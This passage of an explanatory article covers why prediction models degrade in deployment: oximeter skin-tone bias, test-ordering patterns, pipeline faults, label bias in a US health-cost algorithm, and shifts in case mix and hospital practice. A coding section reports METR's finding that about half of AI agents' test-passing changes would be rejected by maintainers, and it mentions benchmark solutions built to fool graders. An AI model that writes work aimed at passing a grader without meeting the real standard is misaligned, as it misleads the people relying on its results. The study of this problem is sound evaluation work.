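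*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements in people. The researchers tested five fingertip models that England's health service had supplied to covid patients for use at home. In 24 intensive care units, staff took oximeter readings from 903 patients immediately before drawing arterial blood, which gives the true oxygen level. This produced 11,018 pairs of readings. The researchers measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer.

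For the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the device. Half of the true levels lay between 94% and 97%, so a shift of one point moves many patients' readings across a threshold. When the true level was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings on light skin were above 94%, and so looked reassuring, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% on dark skin. False alarms, however, were rarer on dark skin.

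The international standard for pulse oximeters judges accuracy by a single figure that combines systematic and random error. Martin and colleagues found that random error dominates this figure, so it hardly reflects the difference between skin tones. The standard also asks for only ten test subjects and sets no requirement on their skin tone. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing on a wider range of people, but Martin and colleagues point out that it would accept a difference of 1.5 points, the top of the range they observed.

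Their patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can make the bias worse, so the figures for people at home may be lower. An earlier study of 400 hospital patients found no effect of skin tone, though it relied on subjective judgements of skin colour. But evidence of practical consequences is growing. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients (2026)* describes a study of interrupted breathing during sleep by the US hospital group Mass General Brigham. Scoring based on oxygen levels detected roughly 20% fewer of the airflow-defined interruptions in Black participants than in white ones.

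These researchers tested only devices, but a predictive model that uses a device's readings also takes in its errors. Suppose a hospital trains a model on oxygen levels from arterial blood and then offers it to patients at home, who use fingertip oximeters. The oximeters' error would first appear after deployment, and most of the missed alarms would affect patients with dark skin. If the hospital had trained the model on oximeter readings, the error would already be in the historical data, and a breakdown by skin tone could reveal it, provided that the records include skin tone and the labels don't themselves depend on an oximeter. Even then, a new instrument could change the bias. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, the gap between dark and light skin almost vanished when researchers replaced the usual light-emitting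 diodes with lasers.

### Missing tests and local habits

The measurement process also includes the decision to measure. Doctors order more tests for patients who worry them, so the fact that a test was done is informative whatever its result. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Seriously ill patients, in the fourth class of the scale anaesthetists use to rate physical health, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in the healthiest class.

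A model can learn to predict risk from whether a test was ordered. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and doctors order a certain blood test for 80 of them and for 90 of the other 900. A patient with an order then has a 47% risk, even before the result is known. If the hospital makes the test routine for all admissions, the risk among patients with an order falls to 10%, but a model that learned from the old pattern still predicts 47%. Antibiotic orders carry the same danger as an input to a model that predicts sepsis. Non-medical changes can also cause this problem. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records (2025)* gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check because their performance reviews depend on it, after which a missing tick may no longer mean what it did.

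Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, measured how well such information travels. Pike trained models on 7,762 intensive care patients at one institution to predict death in hospital, and tested them on later patients there and on patients from 204 other hospitals. The models had three levels of input, each including the one before:

| Inputs | AUROC, same institution | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
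|---|---|---|
| Latest value of each measurement | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurements | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in a patient's physiology improved predictions everywhere. The timing and frequency of measurements improved predictions at the original institution but gave no clear benefit elsewhere, and when Pike gave each hospital equal weight, these inputs made predictions slightly worse. The model with the timing inputs had also performed better in internal tests at the original institution.

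The other hospitals differed in their patients as well as their habits, so Pike also deleted measurements from the records of the same patients. Removing the last 12 hours of measurements did more harm than removing an equal number at random, and the extra harm was more than four times as large for the model with timing inputs as for the one without.

This information can still be worth keeping. When Pike trained on the many hospitals and tested at the single institution, the timing inputs helped, even with the training set cut to 7,762 patients. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, go further and argue that ignoring the pattern of testing makes models transfer worse. They trained models on weekday intensive care admissions and evaluated them on weekend admissions, when testing follows a different pattern. A model that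 learned to predict survival along with when doctors would test and which tests they would choose did better than models that left the testing pattern out. The two findings are compatible, because the weekday and weekend staff of one hospital probably share most of their habits, while 204 separate hospitals do not.

### Telling a data fault from a change in population

Outside medicine, software pipelines produce most inputs, and a fault in the pipeline acts as a change of measurement. For example, a music service might use listening records to predict which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, the inputs can look the same whether people are listening less or the software has failed to match some users to their records and filled the gaps with zeros. More subscribers will leave only in the first case.

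Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show that assuming the wrong cause can make a performance estimate less accurate. They used the covariate-shift method from the previous section, reweighting labelled historical cases to match the new inputs, to estimate a subscriber model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 when listening habits had changed, but by 0.16 after a simulated matching fault. Assuming that performance had not changed would have been off by only 0.09.

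Their alternative reproduces both kinds of change on historical cases whose labels are known:

1. Use the pipeline's own logs to find out what has changed, such as the share of users whose records failed to match.
2. Inflict the same fault on the historical cases.
3. Reweight those cases to resemble the current population, using only data that the fault has left comparable.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it.

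Rerunning the test without one fault estimates how much performance would recover if engineers repaired that fault. This is consistent with the proof that historical data and new inputs are not enough, because the logs add information about the deployment and the third step assumes that cases which match on the comparable data are otherwise alike in both periods.

Leest and colleagues tried the method on twelve public prediction tasks and on data about lost subscribers, trip durations and loan defaults. The differences between populations were real, but the researchers added the faults. With missing-data faults on the twelve tasks, the estimated F1 score was off by an average of 4.8 points if they assumed no change, 4.0 with ordinary reweighting, and 2.6 with the new method. For the accuracy of the subscriber model, the errors were 13.5, 4.9 and 3.0 points. The new method usually did best,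 but assuming no change was slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults.

The estimates can also help engineers decide what to repair first. In one week of a simulated deployment, a matching fault affected a large share of users, but repairing it would have helped little, while a change in how the pipeline coded payments mattered most. Two weeks later the method missed a sharp fall in performance, when the share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled for reasons that the comparable data did not capture. In most of the experiments the method was given full information about the faults, so the results show how well it works once somebody knows what broke. Nobody has yet reported a trial on real incidents.

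### Measuring the same cases both ways

The most direct way to find a measurement gap is to measure the same people with both the old and the new process, run the model on both sets of inputs, and compare its outputs. Because the people are the same, a difference in population cannot explain the result. The average difference between paired readings gives the offset, and their relationship across the range shows the scale and the noise. The number of people who get an alert under only one process shows how much the measurement gap matters.

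Pairing also requires fewer people for the same precision. With the earlier offset of 0.5 and noise that has half the variance of X, measuring 100 people both ways gives an average difference with a standard error of 0.07, so the offset is easy to detect. Measuring a separate sample of 100 people with each process gives a standard error of 0.16, and the analyst would still not know whether the two samples were alike.

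The effort required depends on the second measurement. Software can require very little, since engineers can run the old and new code on the same raw records. Testing a medical device can be much harder. Martin and colleagues needed 24 hospital units, more than two years, and patients who already had a tube in an artery. They recruited more people with dark skin because a study needs enough people in each group to reveal an offset that affects only one group. Even so, only 3% of the oxygen levels they recorded were below 88%, too few for precise estimates of how often the devices miss severe cases.

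Comparing outputs is quick because it requires no labels, but it shows only that the outputs differ. To learn which process predicts better, researchers need outcomes or a trusted reference such as arterial blood. A paired study also leaves out changes in the population or the labeller, and it can't reproduce ordering habits because everyone in it gets both measurements. It also misses changes that the model itself causes. Luijken describes how doctors who know that a model uses body weight might start weighing the patients they are worried about, even though the model's developers used self-reported weights.

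## When someone else assigns the labels

A model can do worse in deployment than cross-validation estimated, even on the same people measured by the same instruments, because someone else judges its answers. A held-out accuracy of 95% means only that the model's answers matched 95% of the held-out historical labels, which might have come from a radiologist who has since retired, a billing system, or a program that runs tests on code. The people who rely on the model may judge differently, or may want to know something for which the historical labels were only a proxy.

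### What a held-out score implies about a new labeller

Suppose there are only two possible labels, such as ill and well. Cross-validation estimates *a*, the share of cases where the model agrees with the old labeller. The old labeller agrees with the new one on a share *b* of cases. The model agrees with the new labeller either when all three give the same label or when the model and the new labeller both differ from the old one, since only one other label exists.

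Let d be the share of cases in which both differ from the old labeller. The model alone then differs in 1 − a − d of cases, and the new labeller alone in 1 − b − d. In all other cases the model and the new labeller agree, so

agreement with the new labeller = 1 − (1 − a − d) − (1 − b − d) = a + b − 1 + 2d.

The overlap d can't exceed 1 − a or 1 − b, and it can be zero if a + b is at least 1. Putting in the smallest and largest values of d gives

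a + b − 1 ≤ agreement with the new labeller ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

(If a + b is below 1, the disagreements have to overlap, and the lower limit becomes 1 − a − b.)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, the model's agreement with the new labeller is between 0.85 and 0.95. In 1,000 cases, the model differs from the old labeller on 50, and the new labeller differs from the old one on 100. If those are 150 different cases, the model is wrong on all 150 by the new labeller's standard. If the 50 all fall among the 100, the model is wrong only on the other 50. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, the agreement is 0.86, close to the bottom of the range.

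A higher held-out score doesn't guarantee more agreement with the new labeller. A second model with a = 0.90 could agree with the new labeller anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time, while the first model can't exceed 95%. If a model reproduces the old labels exactly, a = 1 and both limits equal b. Training that pushes a towards 1 therefore pushes agreement with the new labeller towards 90%, even if the model could have done better.

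The historical records give an estimate of a, but b and d depend on labels that the new labeller has not yet assigned.

### A labeller who misses cases in one group

The old labeller's mistakes may also fall mainly on one group of people. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people in each have a condition. The labeller, a local doctor, records all 200 cases in the first group but only 100 in the second, perhaps because people in that group find it harder to get an appointment.

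A model that copies the doctor's labels exactly scores 100% in cross-validation and misses half of the second group's cases. Breaking the results down by group doesn't reveal the missed cases, because the sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value are all 100% in both groups. The records also make the second group look healthier, with 10% of people ill instead of 20%.

Now suppose that a second model relies on a sign that appears in everyone with the condition and in nobody else.

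| | Accuracy against the doctor's labels | True accuracy | Cases found, first group | Cases found, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the labels | 100% | 95% | 200 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Model that uses the sign | 95% | 100% | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The second model is always right, but 100 of its alerts, all in the second group, count as false alarms under the doctor's labels, so the first model scores better in cross-validation. Worse, an analyst who audits the second model by group will find that half of its alerts in the second group look wrong, and might raise the alert threshold for that group to fix this.

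*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between the recorded label and what people want to know, where the mismatch differs between groups. Label bias therefore depends on what the model is for, so nobody can establish it from data alone. The doctor's records contain no label bias if the purpose is to predict what the doctor will write down.

Such labels are common. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists arrest data, which reflect where police go as well as where crime occurs, and medical records from people with poor access to care, whose illnesses doctors diagnose less often.

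### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year. It based this prediction on a year of insurance claims and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

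*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with costs and health, using the 2013–2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

The algorithm looked fair when measured against costs. Average later costs at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than white patients with the same score.

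This happened because health systems spent an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest mistrust, discrimination and barriers to access as possible reasons. To measure the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

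They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on a held-out third of the data. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
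| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label can nearly double the share of Black patients in the group that gets help, even though the three models differ only modestly by the usual measures and a developer could defend any of the labels.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the label reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to train the algorithm on a label combining health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

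A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since it depends on doctors' diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes, where racial minorities are less likely to have had a diagnosis. A model that predicts diagnoses accurately will therefore underestimate these patients' true risk, even if its inputs include race and ethnicity. If doctors underdiagnosed the Black patients in the 2019 study, the true difference in health was larger than the difference in recorded conditions.

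Developers who can't get a better label can sometimes improve a model by giving it less information. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the Obermeyer data, trained simple and complex models to predict costs, and tested whether they could identify patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Leaving out some inputs can make such a model both more accurate about need and more equitable. The local doctor example helps explain this, because a model can't copy the doctor's labels perfectly without some clue about which patients the doctor overlooks. Such clues improve the held-out score but make the predictions worse.

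Another approach is to check a model against outcomes that the original labeller did not assign. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) did this for models that predict whether an X-ray shows no abnormality. Among patients with the same predicted chance of a clear X-ray, death rates were higher for those whose recorded ethnicity was "Other", and long hospital stays varied with age. These differences are hard to interpret. Older patients might stay longer because the labels miss some of their illnesses, or because hospitals reasonably keep older people longer. The check is reliable only if equally healthy people in every group have the same outcomes.

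### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

Software allows a more direct comparison, because two labellers can judge the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent proposes a code change, and an automated grader accepts the change if it passes a set of tests. In a real project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code.

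The nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) asked four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written changes. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each change. They either accepted a change or asked for revisions and gave a reason.

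METR sent maintainers only changes that had passed the grader and counted the rest as rejected. The exception was a small check in which maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the grader had rejected valid work.

Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

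The grader's pass rate was on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate before the adjustment, and 24.2 points higher after it (standard error 2.7). These gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the agents' attempts and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

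The adjustment is the least certain part of this calculation. With only 47 human-written changes, a 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 55% and 30 points at 81%, so it is very unlikely to be zero. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers are as likely to reject a good change from an AI as one from a person. They might have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects, or guessed from the style that an AI had written others.

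The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These milder failures made up a larger share of the total for Claude Opus 4 than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The choice of labeller makes an even bigger difference to estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 50 minutes if the grader judges success, but 8 minutes if the maintainers do. Both figures are rough because most of the benchmark's problems are of similar length. METR also found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the grader's pass rate, but this evidence mostly vanished when the analysis included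 only models that were the best at their release.

The study doesn't show that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might have solved many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, on old problems from a single benchmark. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

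The agents are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have repeated the blinded review with newer ones. Several newer benchmarks try to build maintainers' standards into an automated grader. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, for which more than 20 open-source developers turned their own standards into grading criteria. One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, but the change fails the maintainer's criteria because the lines would become separated if someone later redirected the function's output.

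Current agents fall well short on these benchmarks. On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The same two models lead on the 100 tasks in Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), with 67.3% and 63.7%. These scores don't measure the gap between labellers, though. Both benchmarks use deliberately difficult tasks, so an agent may fail because the work is hard, because the standard is strict, or both. Separating these causes requires scoring the same changes by both standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this with one set of tests for the requested behaviour and another for requirements that reviewers had raised. It finds that many changes pass the first set but fail the second. The problem therefore persists, but its size for current agents is unknown.

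### Labelling the same cases twice

An analyst can measure disagreement between labellers before deployment by having both label the same random sample of cases. If the old labeller is no longer available, the new one can relabel a random sample of historical records. The analyst can then compare the model's held-out predictions with the new labels. This directly measures the model's agreement with the new labeller, so the bounds are unnecessary. The cases and inputs stay the same, so a drop in the score can only come from the labels.

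The new labeller should not see the old labels or the model's predictions, since either could sway a doubtful decision. The analyst should also send out some cases that do not look suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each of them. They judged 249 tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark, to be broken. Because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, this count leaves out any broken ones among the other 445. Reviewing a random sample of those would have let them estimate how many the filter missed.

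The audit also found that some tests were so strict that they failed correct solutions, and others were so loose that they passed incomplete ones. METR's finding that the grader almost never rejects good work may therefore be true of SWE-bench Verified but not of other benchmarks.

Results need breaking down by group and by direction. In the example of the local doctor, suppose a specialist relabels 200 people from each group. The specialist should find about 40 ill people in each, while the doctor recorded about 40 in the first group and 20 in the second. All 20 disagreements are in the second group, and in each one the specialist recorded an illness and the doctor did not. If two labellers had the same standard and made random slips equally often, they would disagree about equally in both directions, and the chance of all 20 going the same way would be about two in a million.

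If only 1% of people had the condition, a sample of 200 would contain about two cases, too few to draw conclusions from. The analyst could sample more heavily from people who seem likely to be ill, as long as everyone has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting each person by the inverse of that chance corrects for the uneven sampling.

Even a single labeller may give different answers to the same case on different days, so some disagreement between two labellers is just noise. To find out how much, the analyst slips some cases in twice. Suppose the two labellers disagree on 10% of cases. If each of them also contradicts their own earlier label 10% of the time, noise alone could explain the disagreement. If each contradicts themselves only 2% of the time, noise accounts for about two of the ten points, and they hold different standards on roughly 8% of cases. (This assumes that slips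 are independent and equally likely on every case. In practice, they cluster on borderline cases, and a labeller who remembers a case will look more consistent than they are.)

METR's 47 human-written changes served a similar purpose, but they can't fully separate noise from bias. The 68% acceptance rate might mean maintainers are inconsistent, or that today's maintainers are stricter than those who merged the changes. Showing the same maintainer the same change twice would help distinguish these explanations. The two scikit-learn maintainers divided the changes between them, so the study doesn't show how often two maintainers of one project disagree.

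### When no labeller is authoritative

An independent measurement can settle some disagreements about labels. Arterial blood shows what an oximeter should have read, and a blood test can reveal diabetes that a doctor missed. No such test can determine whether code is good enough to merge. Even a project's past decisions are doubtful evidence, because METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes. Cognition also found that the solution a project had merged often needed correcting, and in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks the reference solution differs from the merged one.

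The usual remedy is adjudication, in which several people label each case independently, then discuss any disagreements or pass them to someone else to decide. The engineers in OpenAI's audit formed their own view of each task from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they could use an AI-assisted analysis of it. They escalated disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. Researchers working with AI agents separately reviewed the same tasks and judged 200 broken, compared with the engineers' 249. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the researchers in 4.1%.

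Adjudication works well when someone has misread a case, lacked information or applied a vague definition. The discussion can produce a written rule for later labellers to follow, such as one on whether every line of a warning must go through the new function. But if people disagree about what the label is for, more discussion of individual cases won't help. Accountants could agree perfectly about a patient's costs, and doctors about the patient's needs, and someone would still have to decide whether the model should predict costs or needs.

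Adjudication also misses any error that all the labellers share, because nobody discusses cases on which everyone agrees. Two doctors might each miss half of the 200 ill people in the earlier group. If they miss people independently, they will both miss the same 50 and disagree about 100, so perfect adjudication will raise the number found from 100 to 150. If they miss the same 100 people, they will never disagree about an ill person, and adjudication will find nobody new. Similarly, if one AI program grades a model both before and after release, comparing the grades won't reveal the program's errors, because it makes the same ones both times.

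Planting cases with known answers can catch shared errors. Pigott checked that each task's grader gave full marks to the reference solution and none to a change that did nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also include other solutions for the grader to classify, some valid and others lazy or designed to fool it. Such cases can expose a bad labeller even without a second one for comparison, but only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to test for.

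If the disagreement remains, an analyst can report the model's agreement with each labeller separately, because a single "true" label for each case hides how divided the labellers are. A model can also agree with people more often than they agree with one another. If three maintainers split two to one on every change, two of them chosen at random agree only a third of the time, but a model that always gives the majority view agrees with a randomly chosen maintainer two-thirds of the time.

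Without new labels, the analyst can still work out how much the conclusions depend on the labeller's errors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) models how the recorded label arises from the true outcome. The method can correct the predictions when there is good outside knowledge of that process, and when there is little, it shows how far the predictions move as the assumptions change. In the doctor's second group, for example, the records show that 10% of people are ill. That is the true rate if the doctor finds every case, but the true rate is 12.5% if the doctor finds 80% of cases, and 20% if the doctor finds half. A clinic that would offer everyone in the group a blood test once the true rate reaches 12% needs to know which of these is closest, and can find out by testing a random sample.

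## When the setting changes

A model's results can change even when a hospital uses the same instruments and labellers, because the patients, the working habits, or the people acting on the output are different. Some of these changes make the model's predictions wrong. Others change only the score and leave every prediction as good as before, so a lower score at a new site isn't enough to show that the model's predictions are worse.

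### How common the condition is

Positive predictive value, sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)] in the earlier notation, is the share of patients who get a correct alert divided by the share who get any alert. It therefore changes with the prevalence π, the share of patients who are ill, even if the sensitivity s and the specificity c stay the same. For a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, the results per 1,000 patients are:

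| Prevalence | Correct alerts | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Share ill among patients without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 10% |
| 3% | 18 | 97 | 16% | 1.4% |

Three in five alerts are correct at 20% prevalence, but fewer than one in six are correct at 3%, and staff may well start to ignore the alerts. To bring the share of correct alerts back to three in five without missing more cases, the model would need a specificity of 98.8%.

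The odds that an alert is correct are the correct alerts divided by the false alarms, or π/(1 − π) × s/(1 − c). The second factor is 6 in both rows of the table, so only the first has changed. An analyst who knows the new prevalence can therefore correct the model's predicted risks without retraining it. Here the odds of illness before any alert fall from 1/4 to 3/97, so the analyst would multiply the odds for each prediction by about an eighth, which changes a predicted risk of 60% to 16%.

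Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They set its threshold to catch 95% of cases at each test site. Its specificity was similar on new NIH images (25%) and at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (21%), but its positive predictive value was 1.5% at the NIH and 40% at Mount Sinai, because 1.2% of the NIH images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 34.2% of Mount Sinai's.

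The correction works only under the label shift described earlier, in which the ill and the well each look the same as before. When prevalence changes, that is seldom true. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Wells score, which doctors use to judge whether a patient has a blood clot in a deep vein. Among the hospital outpatients for whom researchers developed the score, 3% of the low-risk group had a clot. In general practice, 12% of the low-risk group did, too many for a doctor to rule out a clot based on a low score. Riley and colleagues attribute this to differences in which patients count as suspected cases.

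### A more uniform mix of patients

AUROC doesn't change under label shift, but it does depend on how much patients differ from one another. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk, given its inputs. At one clinic, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 90%, while at another the two risks are 40% and 60%. At both clinics, half of all patients are ill and the model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.90 at the first and 0.60 at the second.

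At the first clinic, 90% of the ill patients come from the high-risk half and 90% of the well patients come from the low-risk half. A random ill patient therefore has a higher predicted risk than a random well one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they tie with probability 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. The same calculation for the clinic with risks of 40% and 60% gives 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. The AUROC is lower there because the patients are harder to tell apart, not because the model is worse. No other model with the same inputs could rank them better.

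Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for this effect. Suppose a reading X follows a bell curve among the ill and another among the well, with the same standard deviation σ and with means that differ by δ. The gap between the readings of a random ill patient and a random well one then has mean δ and standard deviation σ√2. The ill patient has the higher reading with probability Φ(δ/(σ√2)), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. With two such curves, each extra unit of X adds β = δ/σ² to the log odds of illness. Substituting for δ gives

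AUROC = Φ(σβ/√2).

If each unit of X multiplies the odds of illness by 4, β is 1.39. The AUROC is then 0.84 in a population with σ = 1 and 0.69 in one with σ = 0.5, even though the relationship between the reading and a patient's risk is the same in both.

Conversely, a varied population can hide a real fault. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated both cases. When they cut the standard deviation of the input by a quarter and left its effect on risk unchanged, the median AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. When they raised the standard deviation by half but weakened the input's effect by a third, the AUROC stayed at 0.92. It would have been 0.96 if the effect had not weakened.

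Nieboer and colleagues use a benchmark to tell these cases apart. The analyst takes the model's predicted risks for the new patients, simulates outcomes as if those risks were correct, and calculates the AUROC on the simulated outcomes. An observed AUROC well below this benchmark points to a fault in the model. They tried the method on a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. Two of those studies had similar AUROCs for different reasons. In one, the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark 0.69, so the patients were more alike than in the original trial. In the other, the AUROC was 0.69 but the benchmark was 0.77, which means the model's weights were wrong for those patients.

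Variation of this kind is common even within one country's health service. Riley and colleagues examined QRISK2, which predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, in 364 UK general practices. Its average AUROC was 0.83, but they would expect anything from 0.76 to 0.88 in a new practice. It did worse in practices with older patients and more smokers. That might be because such patients resemble one another more or because the risk factors affect them differently, but Riley and colleagues leave the question open.

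According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), whether a new mix of patients affects a model's AUROC or its calibration depends partly on the direction of causation. A prognostic model often predicts an outcome from its causes, such as heart disease from smoking. A new mix of patients is then a covariate shift, in which each input carries the same risk as before, so calibration holds and AUROC changes. A diagnostic model often predicts a cause from its effects, such as an infection from a fever. A new mix is then a label shift, so AUROC holds and calibration fails. A study that reports only AUROC can therefore raise a false alarm about a prognostic model and miss a serious problem with a diagnostic one. Moving a model to a new setting often causes both shifts at once, as it did for the Wells score.

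### Local practice

Hospitals also differ in whom they test, where they test them and what routines they follow, and a model can learn these patterns instead of signs of the disease. In the classic demonstration, Zech and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition model of the time to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

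| Hospitals in the training data | AUROC on new images from the same hospitals | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The 0.931 is odd because the same model scored only 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone. It did better on the mixture because many pairs there consist of an ill patient from Mount Sinai and a well one from the NIH, and the model can rank those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

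A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was right about more than 99.9% of held-out images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai images came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no mistakes in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could use the department to predict pneumonia.

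A network can recognise which hospital an image came from, but a pneumonia detector doesn't necessarily use that information. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues assembled five collections of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. Every collection had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on images from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

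This experiment is the most convincing part of the study because all five collections were made with the same machines and labelling methods. The comparisons in the table are less controlled, because the hospitals used different equipment and the Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each figure for it is uncertain, but all four unbalanced collections produced a lower AUROC there than the balanced one did.

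Some habits are the same at every hospital, so even a test at another hospital may miss the problem. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A model that learns to spot the tube could do well at many hospitals but be useless in an emergency department, where the patients who need a diagnosis don't have tubes yet.

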